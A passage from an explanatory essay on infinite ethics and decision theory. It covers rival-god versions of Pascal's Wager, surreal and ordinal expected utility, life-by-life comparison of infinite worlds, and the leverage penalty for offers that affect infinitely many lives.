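Chen and Rubio also analyse a case with rival gods, in which Zeus rewards only his own followers, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists. Anyone a god doesn't reward suffers an infinite loss, and if there is no god, everyone has an ordinary life worth 100. If the probabilities are 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If they are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism is best, at 0.3ω + 50. The best choice therefore depends on the evidence for each god, which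 Pascal's Wager was supposed to make almost irrelevant.

Chen and Rubio replace the continuity axiom with a version that allows surreal probabilities. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy this and the other standard axioms chooses as if maximising a surreal expected utility. Their theory doesn't need an ultrafilter, but it covers only choices with finitely many possible states. It can't evaluate the Pasadena game, because adding infinitely many surreal numbers is an unsolved problem. You also have to decide for yourself whether heaven is worth ω or 2ω, whereas Ord's method calculates an infinite total from its finite parts.

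### When you can change only part of an infinite world

Bostrom's infinitarian paralysis arises because ending a famine changes the value of an infinite world by only a finite amount. Tarsney and Wilkinson avoid it by subtracting one world's value from the other's life by life, as Colyvan subtracts the values of options state by state. The table shows two infinite worlds that differ in only three lives.

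| | Life 1 | Life 2 | Life 3 | Every later life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1, so World A is better, although both worlds have infinite total value. Almost every published proposal for extending utilitarian addition to infinite worlds agrees with this principle. The principle can be used to compare two worlds only if the differences have the same total whatever order they are added in.

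Tarsney and Wilkinson also have a version for uncertain outcomes. For each possible life and each level of welfare, you find how much your choice changes the probability that the life has that level, multiply the change by the level, and add up the results. A life adds nothing to the sum if your choice leaves its probabilities unchanged, even if your choice affects how the life actually turns out. For example, random fluctuations might produce infinitely many Boltzmann brains in the distant future, and moving your hand today might affect which ones appear. But you have no evidence about how, so their probabilities are the same whatever you do, and you can ignore them.

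If your choice changes the chances of infinitely many lives, the method still works sometimes. Raising the probability of an infinite happy population from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.01 for each person, and 0.01 + 0.01 + … is infinite in any order, so the method counts this as an improvement. If the population instead contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, the sum is 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 − …, and the method gives no answer.

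Tarsney and Wilkinson think current physics mostly suggests that we can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe. But they give some probability to theories on which our descendants could create new universes or run infinitely many computations. Anything that makes our descendants' survival more likely would then slightly change the chances of infinitely many lives. They conclude that anyone neutral about risk should give such effects absolute priority over finite ones.

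### Choosing at the hub

These methods can compare offers that would make you the hub, the single node that determines what happens to infinitely many others. Suppose one stranger promises a century of happy life to every person in an infinite row, and another promises the same to every second person. Ord's method values the promises at ω and about ω/2. If you think the second stranger is ten times as likely to be honest, say with probability 10<sup>−14</sup> rather than 10<sup>−15</sup>, his offer is worth about five times as much. If both promises were valued at ∞, the offers would tie.

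But 10<sup>−15</sup> × ω is still greater than 3↑↑↑3, and so is ω divided by a googolplex. Any ordinary chance of an infinite prize is therefore worth more than every finite good, as it would be for the reckless agents that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Ord admits that his method has this consequence, but thinks any solution may lie outside our treatment of infinity, because very large finite payoffs cause similar trouble. A stranger could also offer a larger infinity, such as ω<sup>2</sup>, and even a one-in-a-googolplex chance of that is worth more than a certain ω.

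Infinitesimal probabilities suggest a way to extend the leverage penalty to the hub, although neither Ord nor Chen and Rubio propose it. With finitely many dependants, N, your expected leverage is 1/(N + 1) × N. Replacing N with ω gives

1/(ω + 1) × ω = ω/(ω + 1)

which is just below 1. Your expected leverage now has a definite value, instead of being zero times infinity. Chen and Rubio defend infinitesimal probabilities with the example of a fair lottery that has infinitely many tickets. You might gladly accept a free ticket for a $10 prize but refuse to pay any amount for one, which makes sense if your chance of winning is infinitesimal.

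An infinitesimal prior, unlike a prior of zero, lets evidence affect what you do. If the sky opens and your probability rises by a factor of a billion, your expected leverage rises to about a billion lives. You might then pay while still certain that the stranger is lying, as you might with a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3.

Doubts about the penalty are even harder to dismiss than in the finite case. If there is a one-in-a-googol chance that the penalty is a mistake, and the stranger's story would have a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> without it, that doubt alone makes his offer worth ω/10<sup>130</sup>, which is more than any finite good. The doubt could be ignored only if its probability were infinitesimal too.
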